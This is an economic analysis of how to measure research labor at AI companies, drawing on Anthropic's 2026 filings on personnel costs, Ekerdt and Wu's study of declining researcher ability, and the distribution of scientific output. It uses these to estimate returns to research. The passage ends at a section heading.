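Anthropic's first filing, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated October 26. A week later the company filed Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which added the third quarter. EconoTimes reports personnel expenses of $3.152 billion for the first half of the year, 486% more than in the first half of 2025. For the third quarter, Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reports $1.7 billion, or an average of $106,920 per employee per month. The division is

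$1.7 billion ÷ 5,300 employees ÷ 3 months ≈ $106,920

If the $1.7 billion is rounded to the nearest $100 million, the monthly average could be anywhere from about $104,000 to $110,000.

The division also uses the headcount on September 30, the last day of the quarter, instead of the quarter's average. If staff grew at a steady rate from 940 in late 2024, that average was about 4,700. Using it raises the monthly cost to about $121,000, or $1.45 million a year.

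The same assumption of steady hiring makes it possible to compare periods. The expense for early 2025 follows from the 486% increase.

| Period | Personnel expenses | Estimated average staff | Cost per employee per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $0.54 billion | 1,200 | $74,000 |
| First half of 2026 | $3.15 billion | 3,300 | $161,000 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $1.7 billion | 4,700 | $121,000 |

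Revenue provides a rough check on the staff estimates. EconoTimes reports revenue of $1.4 million per employee for the year to September 2025. Anthropic took in about $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to EconoTimes and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Dividing that total by revenue per employee gives about 1,800 employees, and adding revenue from the last quarter of 2024 would bring the number closer to the 2,000 that steady hiring implies.

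Cost per employee more than doubled in a year and then seems to have fallen by a quarter. The fall could be smaller if Anthropic did most of its 2026 hiring early in the year, but to keep cost per employee flat, it would have needed an average of at least 4,350 staff in the first half, a third more than steady growth implies. Anthropic's employees almost certainly didn't become a quarter less able over the summer, so the earlier doubling is doubtful evidence that they had become more able.

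The 2026 figures all come from interim statements, which Rijo notes are unaudited. The reported totals cover everyone on the payroll and don't separate researchers from salespeople. If a fifth of the staff do research and earn three times as much as their colleagues, researchers cost $3.1 million a year each, everyone else costs $1.0 million each, and research accounts for 43% of the wage bill. If that fifth earn the same as everyone else, the share is 20%.

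### Salary, stock and the listing

Most of the pay is stock. 凤凰网's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Business Insider, puts stock awards at $1.1 billion of the third-quarter total. The remaining $600 million covers salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. At average headcount, that is about $940,000 a year per employee in stock and $510,000 in other costs.

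Personnel expenses rose by $2.6 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. EconoTimes attributes $1.9 billion of the rise to stock and $510 million to cash pay. Anthropic linked both increases to headcount growth. But headcount growth alone would have raised personnel expenses only from $0.54 billion to about $1.4 billion, so more than half of the rise came from higher cost per employee.

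Stock expense is hard to match with the work done in the same months. Under American accounting rules, a company generally values a stock award on the day it grants the award, then spreads that value over the years the employee has to stay. If the award also depends on the company going public, the company records no expense until that happens.

Anthropic had many awards of this kind. TecStudio's *Documento da Anthropic revela gasto de US$ 107 mil por mês* (2026) reports a warning in the filing that the listing would trigger billions of dollars in stock expenses, because it would release restricted stock units (promises of shares) held by early employees. The figures before the listing therefore leave out part of the pay for earlier work, which will appear in the figures for the last quarter of 2026. If the charge were $5 billion, the quarterly bill would roughly quadruple with no change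 in staff.

This may also explain the apparent fall in stock expense per employee in the third quarter, which was at least a fifth even against the lowest possible figure for the first half. If newer employees received more of their pay in units that depended on the listing, the expense would have fallen even though their pay did not. One-off awards early in the year would have had the same effect.

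Rijo reports that Anthropic recorded $2.0 billion in the third quarter for matching donations, more than its personnel bill. If the donation-matching program is a benefit that helps the company attract staff, it arguably belongs in their pay. Including it would more than double the cost per employee, to about $263,000 a month.

Employees' wealth is an even worse guide to their current work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) counts 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion restricted stock units. At the listing price of $83, these are worth about $44 million per employee, about 30 times the yearly personnel cost per employee. That average does not subtract tax or the $5.2 billion employees must pay to exercise their options.

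The options have an average exercise price of $2.91. Companies normally set this price at the value of a share on the day of the grant, so most of the gain comes from the rise in the share price since then. At a share price of $83, an employee with 100,000 options at $2.91 would gain about $8 million, while an equally able colleague with the same number at $83 would gain nothing. The gain therefore depends at least as much on when employees joined as on how good they are. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*, reports an estimate that at least 400 early hires will be worth $100 million or more.

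### Why pay per employee doubled

Better staff could account for some of the 2.2-fold increase in one year, but not much of it. 凤凰网 quotes Anthropic's filing as stating that density of talent matters more than its quantity, and a company that can offer valuable stock can be selective in hiring. But if the staff of early 2025 stayed and did not improve, the roughly 2,000 people added by early 2026 would have to be 2.9 times as productive as them to account for the whole increase. That seems unlikely, because many of the new jobs were in sales, and the existing staff had built the models that made the company successful.

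The share price is a more natural explanation, since stock made up 73% of the rise in expenses. If a company gives each new hire the same number of shares, its expense per hire rises with the share price. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the company's $80 billion loss in the first half of 2026 to the rising value of its stock, which forced it to revalue notes that investors held. Its operating loss over the same period was only $693 million. The share price must have risen a great deal for the revaluation to be that large.

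This problem affects cash pay less. Cash pay rose by $510 million while average headcount rose by about 2,050, which works out to about $500,000 a year per additional employee. Whether cash pay per employee rose depends on cash's share of personnel expenses in early 2025. If the share was 56%, the average stayed flat. If it was 40%, the average rose by 26%, still far less than total pay did.

Cash pay can also rise without any change in ability. Kabir reports that competition for the best AI specialists has pushed yearly packages above $1 million. Training a capable researcher takes years, so companies mostly bid for people already in the field.

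Another problem is that the theory behind the index links pay to the value of a worker's output, not the amount of research. A method that cuts the cost of running a model by 10% saves ten times as much money at a company with ten times the computing bill. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in the year to September 2026. A researcher who kept making discoveries at the same rate over that year could have become several times as valuable to the company.

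Anthropic's early pay evidently also reflected what investors expected its research to be worth later. According to 凤凰网, personnel costs were more than twice revenue in 2023, but 15% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

More computing per researcher also raises pay. In Ho and Whitfill's formula, research input is L^(1−ε) × K^ε, where L is labor and K is computing, so one more worker adds research input in proportion to (K/L)^ε. If computing grows fourfold in a year while staff grow 2.7-fold, computing per employee rises by almost half. With ε at 0.67, an additional worker then adds about 31% more research input than a year earlier. This could explain about a third of the rise in pay per employee, measured in logarithms.

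That part of the rise is a real gain in what each researcher gets done, but calling it quality would be a mistake because the formula already includes the extra computing in K. Raising L by 31% as well would count the same chips twice, overstating the growth of research input and understating r. If staff and computing are harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes, both the effect on pay and the double counting are larger.

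Companies also pay to keep people away from competitors. Suppose a researcher adds $3 million a year to Anthropic's profits, and Anthropic would lose another $1 million in sales if the researcher joined a rival. Anthropic could rationally pay up to $4 million, and the last million would buy no additional research.

Companies commonly use stock that employees have yet to earn to discourage them from leaving, since those who leave normally lose it. The 1.03 billion restricted stock units in Anthropic's final prospectus still required further service. At $83 each, they were worth $85 billion, or about $16 million per employee. Selling stock was subject to separate limits. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and another 35% after the company's 2026 earnings.

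Pay can also understate ability. According to Fore, Anthropic increasingly tries to hire people who care more about the work than the money. Someone who believes in a company's mission may accept less than a rival would pay, so Anthropic's researchers could be better than their salaries suggest. This would distort estimates of labor growth only if the discount changed over time.

Tracking individual employees' pay would separate most of these causes. If people who worked at Anthropic in both years got a much larger raise than another year of experience normally brings, the extra is mainly a change in price. If newcomers earn more than existing staff in the same job on the same date, the difference is better evidence of quality. That comparison would have to value everyone's new stock awards at the same share price, or it would again measure when people joined.

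### Accounts from other companies

British company accounts avoid some of these problems because auditors check them at most large companies and they report headcount as a yearly average. OpenAI's British subsidiary is an extreme case, with staff costs that Ingham puts at £2.3 million per employee in 2025.

That is roughly $3 million each, or twice Anthropic's cost per employee in the third quarter of 2026. The gap probably arose because a small office with many researchers received a lot of valuable stock, not because OpenAI's British staff are twice as productive as Anthropic's, as treating pay as a measure of quality would imply. Pay comparisons between companies can also be badly misleading when, as here, one figure covers a research office and the other covers a whole workforce.

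Google DeepMind's British accounts, which Whitfill and Wu used, go back further and are useful for tracking pay over time at one company. But part of that pay is stock in Google's parent company, Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, so its value depends heavily on a business that has little to do with the researchers' work.

The same caution applies to SpaceX, which acquired the AI company xAI in 2026 and then went public at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, as Fore notes. A pay figure for all of SpaceX would include people who build rockets, and the price of the stock that xAI's researchers receive depends partly on rocket sales.

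The available budgets for OpenAI as a whole mostly leave out stock, unlike Anthropic's total. OpenAI's staff costs rose almost eightfold in two years, from $89 million in the 2022 budget that Epoch AI quotes to $700 million in the 2024 budget that Ho and Whitfill use. Headcount rose about 5.5-fold at Ho and Whitfill's growth rate, which implies that pay per employee rose about 20% a year.

The 20% is a rough figure, because the two budgets may define staff costs differently and one was a projection. If all of it reflected better staff, OpenAI's labor grew by 1.03 log units a year instead of 0.85. This faster growth would lower r from 1.29 to 1.07 with labor as the only input. With computing as a second input, growing 3.7-fold a year as Ho and Whitfill assume, r would fall from 0.96 to 0.91. These changes are modest even though they assume that pay measures ability perfectly, because salaries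 rose much less than stock awards.

### Pay as quality or as price

The difference is much larger at Anthropic. The total wage bill grew 5.9-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, a log growth rate of 1.77, while average headcount grew 2.7-fold, or 0.99. Labor growth is therefore 1.77 if the rise in pay per employee counts as quality, and 0.99 if it counts as price.

Bloom and colleagues' method would give a result close to the higher figure. If college graduates' wages rose by 4% over the year, dividing Anthropic's personnel expenses by that wage would still show a 5.6-fold increase in effective researchers, before counting any spending on computing.

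The index that statistical offices use could show quality falling even as a rising share price made the company's pay bill rise sharply. In the invented split from the discussion of Anthropic's job openings, researchers went from 470 of 940 employees to 990 of 5,300. If they earned three times as much as everyone else throughout, their average share of the wage bill was 58%. The index then grows by 0.78 a year, more slowly than headcount, so average quality falls by about 19% a year.

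The next table applies Ho and Whitfill's formula to these growth rates. As in the OpenAI estimate, software efficiency triples each year and computing has a weight of 0.67, but computing grows fourfold a year instead of 3.7-fold, to match the growth of Anthropic's spending on it. The row for cash pay assumes cash was 40% of personnel expenses in early 2025.

| Treatment of pay | Growth of labor | r with both inputs | r if labor is the only input |
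|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-quality index with the invented split | 0.78 | 0.93 | 1.41 |
| Higher pay is all price | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.11 |
| Higher cash pay is all quality | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Higher total pay is all quality | 1.77 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

With labor as the only input, whether r is above or below 1 depends on how pay is treated. With both inputs, r is below 1 in every row. If the pace of progress stayed the same over the year, research productivity, measured as progress per unit of labor, fell by 63% if higher pay reflects only a higher price for labor, and by 83% if it reflects only higher-quality labor.

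The last row is the least believable because it counts the effects of the share price, scarcity and computing as improvements in the staff. The row for cash pay is a more reasonable upper limit on labor growth, unless Anthropic paid its best new hires mainly in stock. Headcount is a better default than the total wage bill until Anthropic or another company publishes pay and staff numbers by type of job.

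## Whether the average researcher declines as a field grows: Ekerdt and Wu

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers roughly halved after 1960, as a growing share of the country's workers went into research. If so, part of the measured fall in research productivity came from a change in who does research. The paper is forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*.

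### How people sort into research

Ekerdt and Wu use a model that the economist A. D. Roy proposed in 1951. In it, people differ in how good they are at each kind of work, and they choose the work that pays them the most. A weak researcher may therefore choose research because she would earn even less elsewhere, while a better researcher chooses management because he would earn more there.

Suppose Ana could earn $200,000 a year in research or $150,000 in management, and Ben could earn $90,000 in research or $80,000 in management. Both choose research. Carl could earn $100,000 in research or $120,000 in management, so he chooses management. If laboratories start paying 25% more for the same research, Carl can earn $125,000 there and switches. The average ability of researchers, valued at the old pay rates, falls from $145,000 to $130,000.

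The average doesn't have to fall. If Carl's research were worth $190,000 and his management $220,000, the same raise would attract him, and the average would rise to $160,000. What matters is how the last person to enter compares with the average of those already there. If m is the newcomer's ability and q is the average, then

percentage change in q for each 1% rise in headcount = m/q − 1

This ratio is an elasticity. It is zero if newcomers match the average, and −0.5 if they are half as able.

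In Ekerdt and Wu's model, people first decide whether to go to college, and graduates then choose between research and other graduate work. A graduate's earnings depend on a general ability, which counts in both kinds of work, and on a separate ability for each. Research can therefore grow because more people go to college or because a larger share of graduates choose research, and these changes can have opposite effects on average ability.

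### What the surveys and the census show

The US census records occupations but not whether someone does research. Ekerdt and Wu therefore use the National Survey of College Graduates, which asks people about their main activity at work. They count a graduate as a researcher if that activity is research or development and the graduate's job is in science, engineering or a related field. They then calculate the share of researchers in each occupation and apply those shares to census data going back to 1960.

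The appendix to the latest version of Ekerdt and Wu (2026), updated in July, extends the period to 2021. The table adds up the appendix's separate figures by sex and race to get shares for the whole labor force.

| | 2024 version, 1960–2017 | 2026 version, 1960–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates' share of the labor force | 10.5% to 37.0% | 9.7% to 38.9% |
| Researchers' share of graduates | 5.6% to 3.7% | 8.0% to 5.7% |
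| Researchers' share of the labor force | 0.6% to 1.4% | 0.8% to 2.2% |
| Increase in researchers' share of the labor force | 2.3-fold | 2.9-fold |
| Estimated fall in average ability | 48.9% | 52.6% |

The introduction to the 2024 version gives a threefold rise in the research share, but that version's figures show a 2.3-fold rise. The newer data show a rise much closer to threefold. In both versions, research grew because far more people went to college, even though a smaller share of graduates chose research.

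Ekerdt and Wu assume that people who switch between research and other work were close to indifferent between the two. To find out how able these people are, they followed graduates who answered the survey more than once between 2010 and 2015. In the 2024 version of their paper, researchers who later left research had earned about 8% less than those who stayed. Among other graduates, those who later moved into research had earned about 20% more than those who did not.

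Both differences suggest that people near the boundary are weaker than the average researcher but stronger than the average graduate in other work. Ekerdt and Wu found the same pattern in a separate government survey, with scientists and engineers in place of researchers.

The surveys followed individuals for only a few years, so the estimate for the whole period depends on how widely pay varies. If less able people enter an occupation and its most able members stay, the gap between high and low earners should widen, and it did for both researchers and other graduates. Ekerdt and Wu then searched for the spread of abilities that best reproduces this widening and the earnings of movers, given the number of people in each group.

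The resulting fall of about half comes almost entirely from the expansion of college education. Graduates were a select tenth of the labor force in 1960, but more than a third by 2017. The parameters that Ekerdt and Wu report for the 2024 version imply that this expansion alone cut researchers' average ability by about 51%. The share of graduates who chose research also fell, which raised average ability by about 4% because the least able researchers were the most likely to choose other work.

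### Why the effect is transitional

Ekerdt and Wu call this decline transitional because it depends on research taking a rising share of the labor force, which can't continue forever. Once the share is constant, doubling the population doubles the number of researchers at every level of ability, so the average stays at its new, lower level.

Stepping on toes (a λ below 1) depends on the number of researchers, so it would keep reducing the return on extra people even if the share of workers in research stayed constant. It gives no reason to expect researchers' pay to become more unequal, so Ekerdt and Wu use pay inequality to try to distinguish it from a decline in the average researcher's ability.

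The distinction changes forecasts of economic growth. With λ set to 1, the idea production function gives

β = (growth in the number of researchers + growth in their average ability) / TFP growth

Ekerdt and Wu use growth rates of about 2.6% a year for the number of researchers and 1.5% for total factor productivity (TFP). If average researcher ability is constant, β is 1.72 and r is 0.58. A 49% fall in average ability over 57 years, or about 1.2% a year, lowers β to 0.93 and raises r to 1.08.

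In Jones's growth model, income per person eventually grows at r times the growth rate of the population. If the population grows by 1% a year, income per person eventually grows by 1.08% a year with the correction and 0.58% without it. An economy growing at the higher rate would double its income per person relative to one growing at the lower rate about every 138 years.

The 1.85 depends on how fast the number of researchers grew, but not on TFP growth, which cancels out when one estimate is divided by the other. The 2024 version is inconsistent about researcher growth. Growth of 2.6% a year compounds to a 4.4-fold increase by 2017, but the paper also reports a sixfold increase. A sixfold increase would require growth of 3.1% a year, and the long-run growth rate would then be 1.6 times as high instead of 1.85.

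The 2026 figures point to a number in between. The same calculation gives about 1.7 if researchers increased sixfold by 2021, which fits with their share nearly tripling in a labor force that more than doubled. The correction is still large, but "nearly doubles" is at the optimistic end. An r above 1 is also less secure than the ratio, because with sixfold growth to 2017 and the same fall in ability, r would rise only from about 0.48 to 0.77.

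Dividing the research wage bill by researchers' own average pay gives a headcount. Any change in their ability cancels out, so this correction is still needed.

### How firm the halving is

Ekerdt and Wu's estimate relies on the strong assumption that the entry of less able people caused the whole increase in pay gaps among graduates since 1960. Pay can become more unequal for many other reasons, for example if companies start paying a larger premium for the same difference in skill.

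Ekerdt and Wu calculate how sensitive their result is to each piece of data. For every 1% of the widening that had another cause, the estimated decline shrinks by about 1.5%. If other causes produced a tenth of the widening, ability would have fallen by around 45% instead of 53%, and if they produced a quarter, by well under 40%. The published confidence interval, only a few percentage points wide, covers sampling error but not this much larger uncertainty.

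Ekerdt and Wu did rule out an aging workforce as the explanation, because pay gaps grew by a similar amount among researchers under 35. They also ruled out a changing mix of jobs, since almost all the widening occurred within occupations. When they adjusted pay for sex and race, the estimated fall was 52.5%, almost the same as before.

The model also overstates the level of earnings inequality among researchers, though it matches the increase. The 2024 version predicts a variance of 0.345 in researchers' log earnings in 1960, while the measured variance was 0.204. Ekerdt and Wu reply that surveys miss some of the highest earners. But if the true earnings gaps were as small as the data show, the model exaggerates how much ability varies, and probably how far average ability fell.

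Another limit is that the model holds the abilities of the whole population fixed, so it measures only the effect of who became a researcher. If better schools made everyone more able over those sixty years, the average researcher's ability fell by less than half, or perhaps not at all.

More direct evidence supports a decline but doesn't establish its exact size. Ekerdt and Wu compare the test scores of Americans in two long-running surveys that began in 1979 and 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later group had lower and more varied scores than those in the earlier group, while the scores of people in other jobs did not shift this way. They also cite Danish research that found a substantial drop in the average IQ of new PhD students as programs expanded after 2002.

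*Student Abilities During the Expansion of U.S. Education, 1950-2000*, by Hendricks and Schoellman, reaches a similar conclusion about education in general. They estimate that falling average ability at each level of schooling reduced wages at that level by 31 to 58 percentage points. Their estimate is relevant here because the college channel produces nearly all of Ekerdt and Wu's result.

Patents also show a decline. Ekerdt and Wu grouped inventors by the decade of their first patent and counted the citations to patents from the first ten years of each career. Compared with inventors who started in the 1980s, those who started in the 1990s received about 13% fewer citations, those from the 2000s 30% fewer and those from the 2010s 43% fewer. These comparisons are between patents from the same year, when newer inventors have less experience, so the data can't fully separate experience from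 ability. Inventors today may also have to learn more before making a discovery, which would reduce their early output even if talent had not changed.

### What carries over to AI

None of this evidence is about AI researchers. But suppose, as an illustration, that average ability at an AI company responds to hiring as average ability among American researchers responded to the growth of research. A fall of 49% for a tripling is an elasticity of about −0.6. Ho and Whitfill put staff growth at OpenAI at 0.85 a year in logarithms. Average ability would then fall by 0.52 a year, and quality-adjusted labor would grow by only 0.33.

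This would require newcomers to be much less productive than existing staff. Staff growth of 0.85 means that a company of 100 people hires about 134 more in a year. If labor grows by 0.33, those 134 add as much labor as 39 of the original staff, so the average newcomer is 29% as productive as the average original employee. After three years at these rates, the average employee would be about a fifth as productive as the average employee at the start.

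Applying the same elasticity to a whole field gives an even stranger result. The number of computer vision authors rose almost 600-fold in ten years, so an elasticity of −0.6 would imply that the average author at the end had about 2% of the ability of the average author at the beginning.

The −0.6 elasticity mostly measures the effect of sending more people to college, which is the main reason not to apply it to AI. AI companies grow by hiring people who would have graduated anyway and worked elsewhere, often in research. With college attendance unchanged, Ekerdt and Wu's 2024 parameters imply that doubling the share of graduates in research lowers researchers' average ability by only about 7%, an elasticity of roughly −0.1.

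Pay data on people who switched jobs support the smaller number. In the 2013–2015 survey data, Ekerdt and Wu found that people who had moved into or out of research earned about 6% less than established researchers. If pay reflects ability, someone arriving from another graduate job was about 94% as able as the average researcher, which implies an elasticity of −0.06.

The next table applies these elasticities to Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI.

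| Elasticity of average ability | Growth of labor | Newcomers' productivity relative to existing staff | r with both inputs | r if labor is the only input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal ability) | 0.85 | 100% | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| −0.1 (graduates changing jobs) | 0.77 | 86% | 0.98 | 1.44 |
| −0.6 (US research as a whole) | 0.33 | 29% | 1.12 | 3.3 |

The smaller correction barely changes r when computing is an input. The larger one raises r above 1, but only if computing keeps growing. With a fixed stock of chips, r would be 0.37. With labor as the only input, r is above 1 in every row, so the choice of correction affects how fast progress would accelerate but not whether it would.

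Newcomers might even raise the average, as in the second version of Carl's choice. In *Selection, Structural Transformation, and the Cost Disease of Services*, Shu found that Americans who moved from manufacturing into professional services earned more than the people already working there, while those who moved into education, health and public services earned less. Whether growth dilutes a field therefore depends on where its recruits come from. An AI company that hires an established physicist or a senior researcher from a rival may improve its average. But hiring from a rival adds no researchers to the field, and it can lower the rival's average.

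AI companies can also be highly selective, which helps only if they can tell who will do good research. Evidence from another field suggests this is possible. *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?* reports that rankings by MIT's economics admissions committee predict applicants' later research success remarkably well.

But even a committee that ranks people accurately has to accept weaker candidates when it admits twice as many, unless the pool of good applicants grows too. A company that hires the best 100 of 10,000 applicants one year and the best 1,000 of 100,000 a few years later can keep the same standard if the new applicants are as good as the old ones. For the same reason, the American decline would stop if the research share stayed constant. The leading AI companies have become far better known and pay far more than they did, so their applicant pools have probably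 grown a great deal.

They can also recruit abroad, which a model of the American labor force captures poorly. In one test, using data from 1970 on, Ekerdt and Wu allowed immigrants to differ from other Americans in average ability. Their figures imply that the foreign-born share of researchers rose from about 13% to 31% by 2021. Allowing for the difference reduced the estimated fall in researchers' ability over those years from 37.6% to 31.7%. They treat the smaller estimate as a limit at best, because it would make the average immigrant 85% more able at research than other Americans in 2021, which they find implausible.

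Some features of AI could make dilution worse than −0.1. A laboratory's first few dozen employees may have been so exceptional that nobody could hire equally good people in larger numbers, and a few researchers may produce a very large share of the results. Pay also tends to vary less than research output, so the 6% pay gap may understate how much less newcomers discover.

A fast-growing field also has an unusually large share of beginners. *Publish or Perish* (2023), which covers 5.6 million biomedical articles, found that more able scientists keep publishing for longer. Beginners therefore include many less able researchers who will soon drop out, which lowers the field's average ability. The paper also found that the quality of an individual's work declines over a career, so having many beginners could raise or lower a field's output overall.

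Researchers could repeat the patent comparison for AI by following authors from their first paper and comparing each year's newcomers at the same career stage. They would have to adjust for the growing number of papers, since more papers produce more citations, and they would miss people who don't publish. For staff at the leading companies, performance reviews and records of who ran which experiments would be better evidence, but only the companies have those. Until such data appear, an elasticity between 0 and −0.1 is a more sensible starting point for AI companies than −0.6.

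## How much depends on a few top researchers

Headcounts and average pay can hide a small group of people who get far more done than anyone else. If fifty people do half of a company's research, hiring thousands of ordinary researchers adds much less labor than the headcount suggests. Ekerdt and Wu's data on people who changed jobs suggest only mild dilution of researcher quality, but they compare pay, which usually varies less than research output.

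### How unequal scientific output is

In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka found that the number of authors with n papers is roughly 1/n² times the number with one paper. For every 100 people who publish once, about 25 publish two papers and one publishes ten. Under Lotka's law, the top authors' share of papers also depends on how many papers the most prolific author writes. The top 1% of authors account for about 19% of all papers if nobody writes more than 100, and about 38% if the limit is 1,000.

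Output is much more evenly spread among scientists with long careers. In *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd estimate that the top 1% of these scientists write 4.0% of the papers and receive about 7% of the citations. In jobs such as cooking, where output roughly follows a normal distribution, the top 1% produce 3.7% of the output. The figures for scientists come from a model that Sinatra and colleagues fitted to scientific careers in 2016, not from raw counts.

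These shares differ from Lotka's mostly because the groups include different people. Most of Lotka's authors published once, and many people who publish once leave research after their studies. A company's research staff is more like the long-career group, although Daniel and Todd also note that highly selected groups tend to be more unequal.

Loose wording can make the inequality seem larger than it is. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) quotes a common claim that the top 10% of scientists get five times more citations than the other 90%, and warns that people often oversell such differences. The top 10% get 36% of all citations if the claim means five times as many per person, but 83% if it means five times the combined total of everyone else. The long-career figures imply about a third, which fits the per-person reading.

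Economists often describe the top of an unequal group with a Pareto distribution. Its exponent α (alpha) determines how quickly people become rarer at higher levels of output: doubling the cutoff divides the number of people above it by 2^α. The top fraction p of people then produce

top share = p^(1 − 1/α)

If researchers' output follows a Pareto distribution with exponent α, the top 1% produce 22% of the total when α is 1.5, but only 5% when α is 3. To be in the top fraction p, a researcher must produce at least p^(−1/α) times the minimum. Average output above any cutoff is a fixed multiple of that cutoff, so the top group's average is also p^(−1/α) times the overall average. Multiplying by p gives the group's share of total output, p^(1−1/α).

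Papers and citations measure what people produced, which depends on their funding and staff as well as their ability. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) tried to isolate productivity by surveying professors at about 150 American institutions. They asked how much salary each professor would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of funding. Someone who can do more with an extra dollar should offer more for it, so the answers reveal how productive professors think they are.

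Within broad fields, a professor at the 90th percentile of productivity is about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. The ratio falls to about 29 after adjusting for narrower fields and other characteristics. Among manufacturing companies, the same ratio is typically between 1.5 and 5.

The professors' productivity follows a Pareto distribution with an α of about 2 to 3 only in the upper tail, so the formula gives shares of that tail and not of the whole profession. Among the top 20% of professors, the most productive 5% of that group would account for 14% to 22% of its productivity.

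Bertolotti and colleagues call their estimates plausible upper bounds. The salary trades were hypothetical, and the answers reflect what professors believe about themselves. The method also can't separate a professor's ability from advantages she has built up, such as a good laboratory. Differences in productivity explain 46% of the variation in output, and the rest comes from differences in funding, time and how much each professor's work depends on those two inputs.

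### Papers, methods and models in AI

Most figures for AI describe papers rather than researchers. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) reports that, among scientific papers that use AI, the top 20% receive about 80% of the citations and the top half receive 95%. Research on AI itself may differ.

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of citations follows a bell curve, fits those two percentages almost exactly and gives the top 1% of papers about 26% of the citations. A Pareto distribution that matches the 80% would give them 53%, but it fits the top half's share less well, putting it at 91%. Estimates of the share going to the very top papers therefore depend heavily on which distribution an analyst chooses.

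*Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) measures how unequally citations are distributed among papers at seven conferences, including NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the largest in machine learning. Papers by equally able researchers can still have very unequal citation counts, because some papers happen to reach a large audience.

*Cultural Differences and Perverse Incentives in Science Create a Bad Mix* (2025) provides a closer measure by counting papers per author at selected computing conferences. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone publishes equally and close to 1 if one person publishes nearly everything, ranges from 0.60 to 0.77. At a Gini of 0.60, the top 1% of authors would account for 13% of the total if papers per author followed a lognormal distribution, and 32% if they followed a Pareto distribution.

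These counts also give the head of a laboratory full credit for every paper that carries her name. If she has four coauthors on each of 20 papers, she is credited with 20, but dividing the credit equally would give her four. Nobody seems to have published the share of NeurIPS or ICLR papers that comes from the most prolific authors, by either method.

The history of individual methods gives more reason to think that a few people matter. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examines gains in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. It attributes most of the gains it could explain to the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer had eight authors. The 2022 DeepMind paper on how to divide computing between model size and training data, another important source of efficiency,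 had 22.

Those author lists leave out a lot of necessary work. The transformer relied on "attention", a technique that three other researchers had published in 2014 for machine translation. The lists also omit everyone who tried other designs that failed.

Breakthroughs are so rare that luck alone would concentrate them among a few researchers. If ten breakthroughs fall at random among 1,000 equally able researchers, at most ten people, or 1% of the field, will have all of them. The eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper may well have been exceptional, but their success doesn't show how much better they were than their peers.

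Companies' lists of contributors don't show how much depends on a few top researchers either. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1, its reasoning model, lists roughly 200 people, 18 of them as core contributors. That total is higher than the trade press's count of 160 staff, partly because it includes people who had left. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 names more than 3,000 people. No company publishes how much of a model's improvement came from each contributor.

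### How much a fixed group of stars dilutes growth

When a few top researchers count for much more than the rest, labor input can grow more slowly than headcount. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 researchers, 50 count as 20 units each and the other 950 count as one, so labor input is 1,950. If the company grows to 10,000 researchers and every new hire counts as one unit, labor input rises to 1,000 + 9,950 = 10,950. Headcount has grown tenfold but labor input only 5.6-fold, so average quality, measured in units per researcher, has fallen by 44%.

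The dilution weakens as the company grows. At the start, an ordinary newcomer is about half as productive as the average employee, so the elasticity of average quality to headcount is −0.49. By the end, the stars are such a small part of the staff that the elasticity is only −0.09. If log headcount grows by 0.85 a year, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI, log labor grows by 0.52 in the first year, 0.67 in the second and 0.76 in the third. Headcount growth therefore needs a larger correction in a company's early years than later.

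The example also assumes that the number of top researchers stays at 50. If it rose to 250, labor would grow 7.6-fold. If it rose to 500, labor would grow tenfold and headcount would give the right growth rate.

A weight of 20 is high too. It means the top 5% do 51% of the work, more than any of the evidence on scientists implies for a group of experienced researchers. The lowest estimate comes from the *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model includes "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the model, the person at the 99.9th percentile is 3.7 times as good as the median researcher.

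The next table replaces the weight of 20 with these other estimates. It assumes lognormal distributions, the same fifty stars throughout and a tenfold rise in headcount. The last two columns apply the average dilution to Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI.

| Basis for the differences | Share of the top 5% | Growth of labor | r with both inputs | r if labor is the only input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
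| Everyone equal | 5% | 10-fold | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Research taste in the forecasting model | 11% | 9.4-fold | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| Citations over long careers | 22% | 8.4-fold | 0.97 | 1.40 |
| Professors' own estimates | 37% | 7.0-fold | 0.99 | 1.53 |
| The invented example | 51% | 5.6-fold | 1.02 | 1.73 |

Even the professors' estimates, which are probably too high, change r by only 0.04 when computing is also an input. With labor as the only input, the correction reaches about 19%, but r was already above 1 without it.

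Citations also exaggerate differences in ability, because some of the variation is luck. If luck accounts for half the variance in the logarithm of citations, the most able 5% of researchers would do about 15% of the work instead of 22%. The smaller share is the relevant one for someone hiring researchers. Daniel and Todd find that past citations predict future ones, so the differences are not all chance, but well-known researchers may attract citations through reputation alone.

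### Whether one star can be replaced by several ordinary researchers

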